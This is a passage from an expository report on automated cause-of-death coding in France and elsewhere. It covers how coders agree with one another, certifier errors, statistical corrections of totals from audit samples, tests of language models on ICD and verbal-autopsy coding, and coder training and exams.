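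### The deaths of 2024 and first estimates for 2025

The division of work hardly changed for the deaths of 2024. The shares in Drees' *Causes de décès en France* (2026) add up to 100%, so they seem to leave out deaths with no certificate. With those deaths excluded, the model's share fell from 21.2% for 2023 to 20.8% for 2024, and the coders' share rose from 15.2% to 15.4%.

The results, published in June 2026, show an age-adjusted rate of 777.9 deaths per 100,000 inhabitants, down 10.7 from 2023. The rate for COVID-19 fell by 6.9, but the rate for other respiratory diseases rose by 5.3, mostly because of influenza and pneumonia. The study does not estimate how closely the 2024 codes agree with those of a conventional campaign.

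Missing and vague information limits these statistics more than the choice between model and coder. CépiDc never received a certificate for 1.8% of the deaths, and another 3.0% had a certificate but no usable cause. A further 16.5% had an underlying cause, such as heart failure or sepsis with no source, that was too vague to be of much use under WHO's criteria. These three groups make up 21.3% of deaths, while the 2023 method disagreed with a conventional campaign on 3.4% of full codes. Vague causes were more common for deaths at home (21.5%) than in health establishments (12.0%), probably because a certifier called to a home often can't see the medical records.

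Drees also published early estimates for 2025, based on certificates received by March 2026. Iris/MUSE and the model had coded almost all of these certificates. The estimates cover only causes that do not routinely need human expertise, so they exclude infectious diseases and external causes.

Drees compared CépiDc's similar estimates for 2024 with the final figures. For large groups of causes, the two rarely differed by more than 1,000 deaths, so Drees advises readers to ignore smaller changes. Deaths from influenza and pneumonia rose by well over that margin, from about 22,000 in 2024 to an estimated 28,000 in 2025. Lung cancer deaths appear to have risen from 31,000 to 32,000, but that increase is too close to the margin to interpret.

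## What counts as a correct code, and how errors change the totals

In all the French agreement figures, the code counted as correct is the one from a conventional coding campaign. Boulet and colleagues say that their test measures consistency with such a campaign, not the quality of the model's codes themselves. CépiDc used a stronger term in its note on the provisional data for 2018 and 2019, calling the codes from earlier years "true labels", and Pita Ferreira used the Portuguese coders as the "gold standard" for AUTOCOD. But coders disagree with one another, and they see only what the certifier wrote.

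### How often coders agree

In 2007, Statistics Netherlands tested its coders on 10,833 death certificates from May 2005. Four coders each coded every certificate by hand, and their agreement on the underlying cause was 78%, close to the nearly 80% that Vargas-Herrera and colleagues report. The Dutch office also measured each coder's consistency over time and found that, on average, coders gave a certificate the same code again 89% of the time.

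Agreement was above 90% for major causes such as cancer and heart attacks, but below 70% for chronic conditions such as diabetes and kidney failure. People with diabetes often have heart or kidney disease as well, so the coder probably has more room to choose which condition started the chain of events leading to death.

Only some of these disagreements point to a clear mistake. The coders agreed that the code assigned in 2005 should change for 2.2% of the certificates, or about 240, but far more often they differed.

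These figures can't be compared directly with the French model's 82%, because the Dutch coders worked on all certificates and the French test covers only those that Iris/MUSE rejected. But they show that a machine could be right and still fail to match a coder. Suppose coders are right on 95 of 100 certificates and a machine agrees with them on 90. If the coders' five mistakes are all among the 90 matches, the machine has made the same mistakes and is right on only 85 certificates. If all five are among the mismatches and the machine gets those five right, it is right on 95.

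A model can disagree with an official code because the code is wrong, but it can also learn errors from the codes it is trained on. The French doctor who reviewed mismatches from the 2020 network agreed with the network slightly more often than with the official database. A model trained on the old Philippine codes, however, would have learned to put murders with an unspecified gun under handguns, and the test would have counted those answers as correct. France had a similar problem with viral hepatitis. CépiDc discovered that its official count of these deaths for 2017 was too high after the network had been trained and tested on that year's certificates. Zambetta and colleagues think this may explain the discrepancies they found for that cause.

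An office can set a better standard with a panel of independent experts, as BLS did for 1,000 workplace injuries. That would be very expensive for a test as large as the French one, which has 391,454 certificates hand-coded during ordinary production.

### Agreement, the ICD rules and the true cause

Suppose the certifier in the breast cancer example had mistaken the tumours in the woman's lungs for a primary cancer and written only "lung cancer". The coder and the machine would both assign C34.9, the code for lung cancer.

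| Question | How to check | Answer in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Does the machine agree with the coder? | Compare their codes | Yes |
| Does the code follow the ICD rules? | Ask experts to recode the certificate | Yes |
| Did the woman die of lung cancer? | Examine medical records or carry out an autopsy | No |

Gamage, Adair and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of errors in medical certification*, likewise separate correct certification by the doctor from correct coding under the ICD rules, and say that good statistics need both. Better software can only improve the coding, and it may reproduce a certifier's mistake more reliably.

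### Rewriting certificates in Vermont

Measuring how often certifiers make such mistakes requires going back to the medical records. McGivern (2018), in *Death Certification*, describes how the medical examiner's office in the US state of Vermont did this. Staff drew 750 certificates at random and kept 601 that met their criteria, all completed by certifiers outside the office. Investigators summarised each person's medical records. Forensic pathologists who had not seen the original certificates used the summaries to write new certificates and settled any differences by consensus.

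About half of the original certificates had a major error, such as a wrong underlying cause or a missing contributing disease. The office then sent certificates to NCHS for coding, and could compare the codes from the old and new versions for 580 deaths:

| Level of detail | Deaths whose underlying cause changed | Share of 580 |
|---|---|---|
| ICD-10 code | 348 | 60% |
| NCHS's list of 113 causes | 289 | 50% |
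| Causes used to rank the leading causes of death | 169 | 29% |

NCHS coded both versions, so most of these changes should come from the certifier's words and not from differences in coding. For 91 deaths, the correct underlying cause did not appear anywhere on the original certificate, so neither a coder nor a machine could have found it there. Putting the right disease in the wrong place matters less, because the ICD rules sometimes still select it. McGivern notes that coding can either increase or reduce the effect of a certifier's error.

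The rewritten certificates may also be wrong. They depend on the quality of the medical records, and the medical examiners disagreed about the underlying cause in 12% of cases before reaching a consensus. Vermont is also a small state, but its medical examiner's office reviews every death certificate, and McGivern suspects that places with less active checks do worse.

Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so the 60% does not mean that Vermont's totals were wrong by close to that much. McGivern reports how many deaths changed category, but not the net change in each category.

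A Dutch comparison suggests that many errors cancel out in the totals. *Nationwide individual record linkage study showed poor agreement of causes of death* linked the death records of 86,987 people aged 50 to 84, who died in 2005, to their hospital diagnoses. The two sources often disagreed about individuals but agreed reasonably well on how common each disease was in the whole group.

*Cause of death coding in Switzerland* (Zellweger, Junker and Bopp, 2019) compared the official underlying cause with hospital diagnoses for 53,605 people who died in hospital between 2010 and 2012. For 83%, the underlying cause was among the diagnoses from the final stay. The share was 90% for breast cancer but only 22% for a stroke of unspecified type. For strokes and related diseases as a group, the share was 89%, so the hospital had usually recorded a disease from the same group under a different code.

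In Switzerland, hospital diagnoses are not an independent record of the true cause of death, because the same doctor usually reports the cause of death and completes the medical file. Hospitals also code diagnoses mainly for reimbursement. Zellweger and colleagues therefore treat agreement with hospital diagnoses as evidence that the coding is reproducible more than that it is valid.

Certifiers' errors also do not always cancel out. *Provider reported challenges with completing death certificates* cites a 2010 study that found New York City's count of deaths from cardiovascular disease was 51% too high for adults aged 35 to 74. If certifiers write "heart disease" too often, a system that codes those words perfectly will still give the wrong total.

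### From coding errors to totals

Coding errors are easier to trace than certifiers' errors, because an office can compare the machine's total with the one its coders would have produced. In the example below, the coders' total counts as the true one.

Of 100,000 deaths, 1,000 are from cause A. A machine finds 92% of them and wrongly assigns 0.2% of the other deaths to cause A.

| | Deaths from A | Other deaths | Total |
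|---|---|---|---|
| Machine assigns to A | 920 | 198 | 1,118 |
| Machine assigns elsewhere | 80 | 98,802 | 98,882 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The machine correctly classifies 99,722 deaths as due to cause A or not, so it is 99.7% accurate. Yet it assigns 1,118 deaths to cause A, almost 12% too many. Accuracy is not very informative here because cause A is so rare that a machine that never assigned a death to it would still be 99% accurate.

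Now suppose that a new treatment halves the deaths from cause A to 500, while the total number of deaths and the machine's error rates stay the same. The machine finds 460 of the 500 and wrongly adds 199 deaths from other causes, so it reports 659. The reported number falls by only 41%, although the true number falls by 50%. The wrongly added deaths hide part of the improvement because they come from the other deaths, which have hardly changed in number.

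In general, if N is the number of deaths, T the true number from the cause, r the recall and f the share of other deaths that the machine wrongly adds:

reported number = r × T + f × (N − T)

An office that knows r and f can turn the formula round:

T = (reported number − f × N) ÷ (r − f)

For the first year, this gives (1,118 − 200) ÷ (0.92 − 0.002) = 918 ÷ 0.918 = 1,000. For the second year, it gives 459 ÷ 0.918 = 500.

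Whether the machine overcounts or undercounts a cause depends on how common the cause is. With these error rates, the missed and wrongly added deaths balance when about 2,440 of the 100,000 deaths are from cause A. The machine overcounts when there are fewer deaths from cause A than that, and undercounts when there are more. If 10,000 deaths were from cause A, the machine would report 9,380.

The same error rates can therefore distort a comparison between two regions. If each has 100,000 deaths, with 2,000 from cause A in one and 500 in the other, the machine would report 2,036 and 659. The published ratio would be about 3 to 1 instead of the true 4 to 1.

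They also make it risky to apply one year's percentage to another year. In the example, the overcount grows from 12% to 32% when the true number halves, although the machine works as before. An office that tried to correct the second year's count by dividing it by 1.12 would get 588 instead of 500. This risk applies to warnings like the French ones, which give percentages estimated partly from other years.

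Precision changes with the true number too. It is 920 ÷ 1,118, or 82%, in the first year and 460 ÷ 659, or 70%, in the second. If an office knows both precision and recall for the same set of deaths, it can find the error in the total directly:

reported number ÷ true number = recall ÷ precision

In Boulet and colleagues' simulation of the 2023 method, recall for congenital conditions was 0.955 and precision was 0.992. Dividing recall by precision gives 0.963, so the total should be a little under 4% too low. The method counted 2,395 deaths, where a conventional campaign would have counted 2,489.

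### Correcting a total with an audit sample

An office can estimate its machine's error rates by comparing the machine's codes with human coders' codes in a random audit sample.

Statisticians were studying the effect of classification errors on totals long before machine learning. Bross described it in 1954, and van Delden, Scholtus and Burger examined it in 2016 for official statistics that combine several sources. *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (Meertens, Diks and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of correcting a total. One of its examples is counting houses with solar panels from aerial photographs, but the same arithmetic applies to deaths.

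The misclassification estimator is the inverted formula above, with r and f taken from the audit sample. It relies on how often the machine assigns the correct code to deaths from a given true cause.

The calibration estimator starts from the machine's code and uses the share of deaths under each code that really belong to cause A. In the example, that share is 82.3% among the deaths the machine assigns to cause A and 0.081% among the rest:

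0.823 × 1,118 + 0.00081 × 98,882 ≈ 1,000

Prediction-powered inference, a more recent name for a general approach, is even easier to use for a simple total. The office takes the machine's total and adds the average difference between the human and machine codes in the audit sample, scaled up to all deaths. In a sample of 10,000 certificates, the coders would on average assign 100 to cause A and the machine 111.8. The difference is −11.8 per 10,000, or −118 for all 100,000 deaths, so the corrected total is 1,118 − 118 = 1,000. Survey statisticians have long used the same calculation under the name "difference estimator".

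This approach provides a margin of error that does not depend on the machine being good. It also keeps the total number of deaths the same, because the coders and the machine each assign exactly one underlying cause to every certificate, so the corrections for all causes add up to zero.

The correction still depends on which certificates happen to be in the sample. The table shows the typical error this causes (the standard error) for an audit of 10,000 certificates. The last column shows what happens if deaths from cause A then halve to 500 and the office reuses the old audit sample.

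| Method | Typical sampling error, first year | Estimate for the second year (true number: 500) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | None, but 118 too high | 659 |
| Misclassification estimator | About 57 | 500 |
| Calibration estimator | About 49 | 623 |
| Adding the average difference | About 53 | 541 |

Without the machine, the office could estimate the total by multiplying the 100 deaths in the audit sample by ten. The typical error would then be about 100 deaths, roughly twice the error when the office also uses the machine's codes. To match the smaller error without the machine, the office would need to code about 36,000 certificates by hand.

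With a new random sample each year, the calibration estimator is the better of the two methods that Meertens and colleagues compare, as Kloos, Meertens, Scholtus and Karch had already proved in 2020. But it loses this advantage when the office reuses an old sample and the number of deaths changes. The estimate of 623 is too high because the office still uses a precision of 82%, although the machine's precision has fallen to 70%. Meertens and colleagues show that this error always makes a rise or fall look smaller than it is. A larger audit sample does not reduce the error. They therefore advise against using the calibration estimator for a time series unless the office has new training and test data for each period.

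All three methods recover the total that the coders would have produced. If the coders share a mistaken habit, the correction puts the resulting errors back into the total. Correcting for certifiers' errors as well would require a sample like Vermont's, with medical records for each death.

### When the correction fails

Totals for rare causes are the hardest to correct. France had only 60 deaths from complications of pregnancy and childbirth in 2024, so a random audit of 10,000 certificates would contain about one. One more or one fewer would change the estimate greatly. It makes more sense for coders to handle every such certificate they can identify, as they do in France.

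The misclassification estimator cannot be used for a cause that the machine never assigns. In the Portuguese study, coders placed 35 deaths in the ICD chapter on pregnancy and childbirth, while AUTOCOD, which had no training on maternal deaths, placed none there. Its recall and rate of false cases for that chapter were both zero, so the formula would divide by zero.

Even for a more common cause, a correction based on a small audit can make the total less accurate. If the office in the example checked only 1,000 certificates, adding the average difference would typically introduce an error of about 167 deaths, more than the 118-death error it is meant to remove. The office would need to check about 2,000 certificates before the correction was likely to help. With several causes, the misclassification estimator also requires the rate at which each cause is coded as each of the others. For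 the 86 causes on the European shortlist, that means an 86 × 86 table of 7,396 rates, and a normal audit would estimate most of them from a few certificates or none.

Small areas have the same shortage of data. A district with 2,000 deaths would have only 200 certificates in a 10% audit, about two of them from cause A. The office could use the national error rates instead, but the formula may then give a negative number of deaths. If the district had no deaths from cause A, the machine would wrongly assign four deaths to it on average. In a year when it assigned only three, the formula would give −1.

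National error rates may also be wrong for the district. For 2023, CépiDc used 2,310 supplementary medical parts from investigations after death, and 1,843 of them came from the Paris forensic institute, which supplies an ICD-10 code for the cause of death. Most regional institutes send few. CépiDc therefore has better information about violent deaths in Paris than about similar deaths elsewhere, so one error rate is unlikely to fit both.

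The misclassification estimator gave the right answer for the second year only because the machine's error rates had not changed. Meertens and colleagues assume this for short periods, such as from one quarter to the next, reasoning that the true category determines the data the machine receives, as a disease causes its symptoms. The assumption is reasonable for deaths as long as certifiers keep describing the disease in the same way. A new form, a new disease or a change in the coding rules can change the error rates.

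A very small change in the machine's error rate can create a false trend. Suppose the true number stays at 1,000, but the machine starts to wrongly add 0.3% of deaths from other causes instead of 0.2%. It now reports 1,217, which the formula, still using the old rates, corrects to 1,108. The office would announce an 11% rise that had not happened.

The French model's error rates differ between years. Before any manual coding, its choice matched the coders' choice on 79.8% of rejected certificates from 2016 and 2017 and on 83.5% of those from 2023. Nearly half of the test certificates are from the two older years. Boulet and colleagues acknowledge they have not yet studied how changes in the mix of causes since then affect their estimates.

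Measuring a model's errors on certificates it was trained on makes the errors look too rare. In France, the model that chooses among the proposed underlying causes picked the wrong type of proposal for 13.9% of its training certificates and 17.1% of the test certificates. An office that relied on the training certificates would underestimate the error rate on new ones by about a fifth, so its correction would probably be too small.

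### Whether offices correct their death totals

It is unclear whether any statistical office corrects its published death totals in this way. The French reports on deaths in 2018, 2019 and 2023 describe no such correction, though they include warnings about particular causes. The official descriptions of MedCoder do not give the error rates that users would need to make the correction themselves.

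CépiDc has most of what it would need to correct its totals for coding errors. For 2023, it kept 33,926 hand-coded certificates out of training. They came from random draws and the research panel, and make up about one in seven of the certificates that Iris/MUSE rejected. The sample is new each year, so CépiDc would avoid the problem of reusing an old one. A correction would work well for common causes but poorly for rare ones. It also would not fix errors made by Iris/MUSE, because the sample does not measure them.

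During the emergency campaign, coders handled about 19,600 certificates from the research panel for 2018 and 2019. Zambetta and colleagues used only half of the hand-coded certificates from those years for training. The other half could have served as an audit sample, giving a direct but rough estimate of the network's errors in those two years instead of one taken from other years.

Correcting a total does not correct any individual record. In the example, the office would publish 1,000 deaths from cause A, but its database would still contain 1,118, with no indication of which ones to remove. Researchers who counted the records would get a different number from the official one. The office could publish both the coded count, for people who use the records, and the corrected estimate with its margin of error, for people who follow the trend.

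## Language models as a source of suggested codes, 2023 to 2026

The models that France and the United States use for death coding learned the task from certificates that already had codes. A general language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, learned to predict the next word or part of a word in a huge body of ordinary text. An office can describe the task in a prompt, add the certifier's words and ask for an ICD code, without training the model on national data. This could help countries with few coded certificates, and any country that has to use codes with no past examples, as happened with COVID-19 and will happen with ICD-11.

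A language model can also give reasons in prose, but it may write a code that does not exist. Its code for the same prompt can change between runs or after the supplier releases a new version, whereas Iris gives a phrase the same code every time.

### Prompting without training

*Coding historical causes of death data with Large Language Models* (Pedersen, Islam and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test on British death registers. In November 2023 the team prompted three models, all released that year, to code the causes of 19,361 deaths in Ipswich, Kilmarnock and the Isle of Skye between 1861 and 1901. Experts had already coded these causes by hand.

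| Model (2023) | Exact code | First three characters only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 58% | 25% | 83% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31% | 38% | 69% |
| Llama 2 | 9% | 31% | 40% |

The study counts the total as correct, so it would accept C50.4 where the correct code is C50.9. Pedersen and colleagues argue that a person can easily add the fourth character, because each three-character code has at most ten subdivisions. The first column matters more for an office that wants to count the codes without a person reviewing them.

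A support vector machine, a much older method, reached 89% after the team trained it on coded deaths from the same registers. GPT-4 scored 90% on terms still in use and 75% on archaic ones, so archaic terms explain part of its shortfall.

The models were instructed to answer with an invented code, Æ99.9, when unsure, rather than guess. GPT-4 used this code for only 247 causes, while about 3,000 of its other answers were wrong or unusable. Llama 2 never used it. These models are now three years old, and their scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

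### Constrained decoding and retrieval

Constrained decoding prevents invented codes. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. The program running the model then removes the tokens that cannot continue a valid entry in the classification. Suppose the only valid entries were "malignant neoplasm of breast", "malignant neoplasm of bone" and "malignant neoplasm of brain". After "malignant neoplasm of", the program would allow only "breast", "bone" or "brain", even if the model gave "chest" a higher probability. The finished text always matches a valid entry, and the program looks up its code. The code may still be wrong, because the model could choose "bone" for a death from breast cancer.

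Coutinho, Correia and colleagues used this method on Portuguese certificates in *ICD coding of death certificates with generative language models* (2026). Their program generates ten candidate titles for each certificate and ranks them by the average log probability of their tokens. Averaging keeps long titles from ranking lower merely because they have more tokens.

The program then divides each of the ten scores by a number called the temperature, which the team set to 0.01, and turns the results into probabilities with the same formula as the BLS injury model. If two candidates score −0.02 and −0.05, the first gets a probability of 0.95. With a temperature of 1, it would get only 0.51. The choice of temperature doesn't change the ranking, but it strongly affects the confidence score, so an office would have to check the scores against coders' codes before using them to decide which certificates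 need human review.

With retrieval, a search program compares the certifier's phrase with the classification and adds the closest entries to the prompt, so the model does not have to rely on what it learned about ICD codes in training. If the search misses the right entry, the model may pick a wrong one from the list. CépiDc has combined retrieval with mapping tables to match its French dictionary to ICD-11, but in that project retrieval helps to build the dictionary and is not used to code certificates.

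### A small model trained on Portuguese certificates

Coutinho and colleagues trained LLaMA 3.2, an open model that Meta released in 2024, rather than relying on prompting alone. They used 674,508 certificates from 2014 to mid-2021 for training and 84,292 others from the same period for testing. They chose versions with one and three billion parameters, which are small by current standards, because privacy rules required the data to stay on local servers. The three-billion-parameter version performed no better than the smaller one.

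The team compared BERTimbau, a Portuguese version of BERT, with two ways of using LLaMA. BERT is an older kind of language model. When used for coding, it picks from a fixed list of codes instead of writing an answer.

| Model | Released | Full code | First three characters | Chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTimbau | 2020 | 80.8% | 85.6% | 92.4% |
| LLaMA 3.2, picking from a list | 2024 | 81.1% | 85.6% | 92.4% |
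| LLaMA 3.2, constrained decoding | 2024 | 80.6% | 85.7% | 92.5% |

The percentages show agreement with Portugal's coders on the underlying cause. The differences are too small to justify choosing the newer kind of model for accuracy, but it has the advantage that one model can do several tasks. The team also used it, with the same design, to code all the causes on a certificate. It produced 82% of the coders' codes, but about half of its codes were not among theirs.

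Results for the underlying cause varied widely by type of cause and by age. With constrained decoding, agreement on the full code was 91% for cancers and other tumours, but 44% for external causes and 53% for people under 25. The F-measure, averaged with equal weight for each code, was only 20%.

The team also held back 57,089 deaths from the last six months of 2021, and agreement on these fell to 74.7%. This figure is a better estimate of performance in production, where a model always codes deaths later than those it learned from. Another 71 certificates from those months had codes that never appeared in the main data, and the model got one of them right. It can in principle write the title of a code it has not seen in training, but it nearly always chose a more familiar one.

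Even the 74.7% may be slightly too high, because the input sometimes included notes that coders had added to the record, and a model run before the coders started would not have them.

Coutinho and colleagues also tried giving coders a short list instead of a single code. Their method, conformal prediction, uses certificates kept out of training to work out how many codes each list needs to include the coder's choice 90% of the time. One code was enough for most certificates, and the list grew when the model was uncertain. The 90% is an average, so the rate may be much lower for a rare cause, and it holds only while new certificates resemble the ones used to set the list length.

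The team estimated weekly totals by adding up the model's probabilities, which gave slightly smaller errors than counting its first choices. If pneumonia is the first choice on ten certificates, each with a probability of 0.6, it contributes six deaths instead of ten, and the other four go to the alternatives.

### Codes with few past examples

A language model's general knowledge should help most when a code is new. Popescu, Della Mea and Roitero tested this at the University of Udine in *Few-Shot Learning of Medical Coding Systems* (2025), using American death certificates. They trained BERT (2018) and Mistral 7B (2023) on 1 to 100 examples of each code, then tested both on 100,000 certificates. One version of Mistral generated the code and the other generated its title.

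| Examples per code | BERT | Mistral, writing codes | Mistral, writing titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 37.0% | 74.0% |
| 10 | 9.3% | 63.6% | 77.2% |
| 50 | 75.7% | 84.7% | 86.4% |
| 100 | 87.5% | 87.4% | 88.7% |

Titles probably work better because they are ordinary medical language, whereas "C50.9" has no meaning outside the classification. But the test also favoured titles. The public American data contain only codes, so the researchers converted each condition's code back to its ICD title, and a model that writes titles could often copy the right one from its input. Real certificates, with abbreviations such as "CA breast", would make copying harder.

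The advantage almost disappears with 100 examples per code. A national office has far more than 100 for common causes, so it would gain mainly on rare and new causes.

### Models released in 2026

No one seems to have published a test on death certificates of a model released in 2026. The nearest evidence comes from American hospital billing. Vals AI's *MedCode*, updated on 29 October 2026, uses 2,755 patient records that two professional coders each coded before resolving their disagreements. The models receive the notes from a whole hospital stay and must list the diagnosis codes.

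| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2026 | 63.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2026 | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2026 | 49.8% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 49.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 48.5% |

These scores do not predict how well the models would code death certificates. Most errors in the test were diagnoses the model missed in the notes, whereas a death certificate already lists the conditions. The American billing classification is also more detailed than the ICD-10 used for deaths, and the test does not require the model to select an underlying cause.

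Still, the ranking shows that a newer model can score lower than an older one. Claude Opus 5.5 scored almost 14 percentage points below Opus 5, and GPT-6 Astra scored slightly below GPT-5. An office that moved to a supplier's newest model could make its coding worse or cause a break in its statistical series, even if it changed nothing else. It would need a bridge study for each new version, as it would for new rule-based software.

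### Confidence and difficulty

An office also needs to know which suggested codes to distrust. Popescu, Roitero and Della Mea studied this in 2026 in *Integrating Confidence, Difficulty, and Language Model Calibration for Better Explainability*, using an English medical version of BERT from 2021. They trained it on 400,000 American certificates, again with ICD titles in place of the certifier's words. It matched the official underlying cause on 99.0% of 100,000 other certificates. The model only had to select the underlying cause from conditions that already had codes. The rule-based program ACME usually makes that selection in the official data, which means that much of the 99.0% is agreement with ACME.

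To check the confidence scores, the team grouped the predictions by score and compared each group's average score with its share of correct codes. The average gap, weighted by group size, was 1.4 percentage points, but the largest was 31. The two figures differ so much because nearly all the predictions were in the top group. For example, if 98% of predictions had a gap of 1 point and 2% had a gap of 30, the average would be only 1.6. Adjusting the temperature reduced the average gap to 1.1 points but increased the largest to 42. Popescu and colleagues consider this acceptable if people review all the low-confidence cases.

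They also gave each certificate a difficulty score, based on how strongly small changes to each word would affect the model's output. Certificates with conditions that never appeared in the training data had the highest scores on average. This could help an office find unusual certificates that the confidence score does not flag. But the model usually got two stroke codes, I63.8 and I61.2, wrong on certificates with very low difficulty scores, so a low score does not guarantee that the code is correct.

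### Whether an explanation shows why the model chose a code

Iris and DORIS can list the rules that produced a code. A language model can write an explanation for its code, but it generates the explanation token by token, just as it generates the code, and nothing in that process ensures that the explanation describes how the model arrived at the code. The explanation may give a good medical reason when the model's choice depended on how often a word and a code occurred together in its training text.

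A coder can still check whether the explanation supports the code. In the WHO example with "atherosclerosis and stomach cancer" on the lowest line, the rules select atherosclerosis because it starts the first chain mentioned. If a model gives that code and that reason, the coder can check both against the manual. This shows that the code is right, but not that the model used the rule to choose it.

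Changing the certificate is a better test of the explanation. If the certifier had written "stomach cancer and atherosclerosis", the rules would select stomach cancer. If the model still chose atherosclerosis, its choice would not depend on the order cited in its explanation. Choosing stomach cancer would support the explanation but not prove it, because the model could have learned the pattern in some other way.

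Pedersen and colleagues observed that the 2023 models changed their answer when a user said it was wrong. Asking a model to defend or reconsider a code is therefore a poor way to check it. Coutinho and colleagues plan to add explanations to the Portuguese model, both to increase coders' trust and to help them find errors. These aims can conflict, because a convincing reason for a wrong code would increase trust and hide the error.

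Popescu and colleagues instead calculated how much each word contributed to the model's choice. This is more direct evidence because it comes from the model's own calculations. They present three correct and three incorrect cases. For a death from prostate cancer, "prostate" contributed more than "malignant neoplasm", which makes sense because many cancers share the second phrase. But in one error, the correct cause contributed more than the one the model chose. Six selected cases cannot show how often this happens, and a list of influential words does not show which coding rule, if any, the model followed. Popescu and colleagues describe the method as a complement to other checks.

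### Verbal autopsy

In many low-income countries, most deaths have no medical certificate. For these deaths, interviewers ask a relative about the person's symptoms and last days, and a doctor or computer program infers the cause. This procedure, called verbal autopsy, is closer to diagnosis than to coding, because nobody has yet named a disease.

*LAVA* (Chen, McCormick and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on interviews about 11,978 deaths in India, Mexico, the Philippines and Tanzania. Doctors had established the causes under strict clinical criteria. GPT-5's first choice was correct for 48.6% of adults (from 34 possible causes), 50.5% of children (from 21) and 53.5% of newborns (from 6). This was 5 to 10 percentage points better than earlier statistical methods. Among adults, it identified over 90% of maternal deaths but often confused heart attacks with strokes. The data are from 2007 to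 2010 and are available to researchers, so some may have been in the training text of GPT-5, which was released in August 2025.

Verbal autopsy mostly serves to estimate how common each cause is, and errors about individuals can cancel out. The usual measure compares the estimated shares of deaths with the true ones:

accuracy = 1 − (sum of the differences in share) ÷ (2 × (1 − smallest true share))

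If the true shares of three causes are 50%, 30% and 20% and the estimates are 40%, 30% and 30%, the differences add up to 0.2 and the accuracy is 1 − 0.2 ÷ 1.6, or 0.875. For adults, GPT-5 averaged 0.73, compared with 0.71 for LCVA, a statistical model designed for verbal autopsy. Adjusting GPT-5's probabilities to fit the mix of causes at the other study sites raised its average to 0.77, but lowered its accuracy on the Tanzanian island of Pemba from 0.58 to 0.53. A correction based on one population can make estimates for another less accurate, and this also applies to the audit samples that offices might use to correct their totals.

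*Computer assisted verbal autopsy* (Wen, Assalif and colleagues, 2025) compared three GPT models with physicians on 6,939 deaths in Sierra Leone. GPT-5 (2025) scored 0.71, GPT-4 (2023) 0.61 and GPT-3.5 (2022) 0.56 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is complete agreement with the physicians. Two established statistical programs scored 0.44. The physicians had read the same interviews and had no confirmed diagnoses, so the scores measure agreement with their judgement, not with the true cause of death. The study excluded the 42% of deaths on which two physicians initially disagreed, which were probably harder to classify.

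Wen and colleagues chose settings meant to keep the output stable, but the GPT models did not always give the same cause when the team ran a few records again. Because of the time and cost, the team did not measure how often this happens on a large sample.

### Which offices use language models

No national office seems to count codes from a general language model that it merely prompts. The models in production are more specialised.

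| Country | Model | Status for death coding |
|---|---|---|
| France | Transformer trained from scratch on certificates | In production |
| United States | MedCoder's machine-learning model | In production |
| Portugal | LLaMA 3.2 (2024), trained on certificates | Coders have tried prototypes |
| South Korea | Korean medical version of BERT | Feasibility test |

France has used a neural network in regular production starting with the deaths of 2021, so Popescu and colleagues are wrong to write that mortality coding institutions do not yet use machine learning for the underlying cause in practice. In the United States, the National Center for Health Statistics states in its inventory entry that MedCoder is none of the general commercial AI products on the government's list. MedCoder is therefore unlikely to be a commercial chatbot, but this does not establish what kind of model it uses.

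*Machine learning for automated cause-of-death classification from 2021 to 2022 in Korea* (Lee and Im, 2025) reports on models trained on South Korean deaths from 2021 and tested on 306,898 from 2022. In 95% of cases, one model reproduced the tentative cause that the statistics office's existing software selects from the certificate. Another matched the final official cause in only 63%. Coders also consult 22 kinds of administrative record, such as police investigations and cancer registries, but the model had only the certificate, and a better language model could not recover information missing from it.

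For 2026, CépiDc planned to set up a formal validation procedure for new models, with a test set and a committee, and a way to return to the previous model if a new one performs worse. It also planned to study adding an AI model to Iris for international use. If that succeeds, countries without the staff to build their own model could get one with the software they already have.

Verbal autopsy programmes are closer to using general models routinely. The survey platform in Sierra Leone already includes GPT-4, and physicians see its suggestion only after entering their own code. *AI tool targets death data gaps in poor regions* describes plans by the health organisation Vital Strategies and its partners for limited trials of another tool in South Africa and Bangladesh. That tool's training data come from deaths with causes confirmed by post-mortem investigations.

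Portugal's health directorate is considering publishing its model's suggested codes as approximate early statistics, and also showing them to coders, who would accept or change them. Coders who tried the prototypes told Coutinho and colleagues that the suggestions fitted easily into their work and made it more efficient. They also wanted to be able to ask the model questions. These opinions come from interviews and meetings, and the study did not measure whether the coders worked faster or made fewer errors.

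## What coders do when a machine suggests the code

Portugal's coders welcomed the model's suggestions, but an office that shows its coders suggested codes also depends on them to notice the wrong ones. Their training may not prepare them for this, because it mostly teaches them to work out a code themselves.

### Training and the international exam

New coders at NCHS must take courses in anatomy and medical terminology, the ICD, and basic coding of underlying and multiple causes. In *Nosologists*, a CDC blog post about the agency's coders, one coder says it takes five years or more on average to become competent. Until 2011 many state offices coded their own certificates, and a new employee there usually spent a year to a year and a half in formal training before starting to code. NCHS accepted data only from coders who had completed its training.

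The international exam for mortality coders never had that force. The WHO-FIC Network, a group of expert centres that support WHO's health classifications, developed it with the international federation of health information managers, now called IFHIMA. The two have worked together on training and certification since 2004 to improve the data and the status of coders, according to WHO-FIC's *Training and Certification to Promote High-Quality Data* (2012).

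Candidates code sample death certificates and name the rules they used to select the underlying cause. *Documenting Death* (Nunn, 2011) gives the pass mark as 80%. Under the marking scheme in the WHO-FIC Education Committee's minutes (2008), the right code earns 3 points and each correct rule earns 1. A code that is wrong only in the fourth character earns 1.5 points, and each unnecessary rule loses the candidate half a point. On a question with two rules, a candidate who names both but answers C50.4 instead of C50.9 gets 3.5 points out of 5, or 70%.

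| Pilot exam | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United States, October 2007 | 18 | 16 passed, and the other two scored 78 and 79 |
| South Korea, December 2007 | 62 coders, 19 trainers | 47 coders and 14 trainers passed |
| United Kingdom, February 2008 | 4 | All passed |
| Japan, February 2008 | 7 | Best score about 65% |

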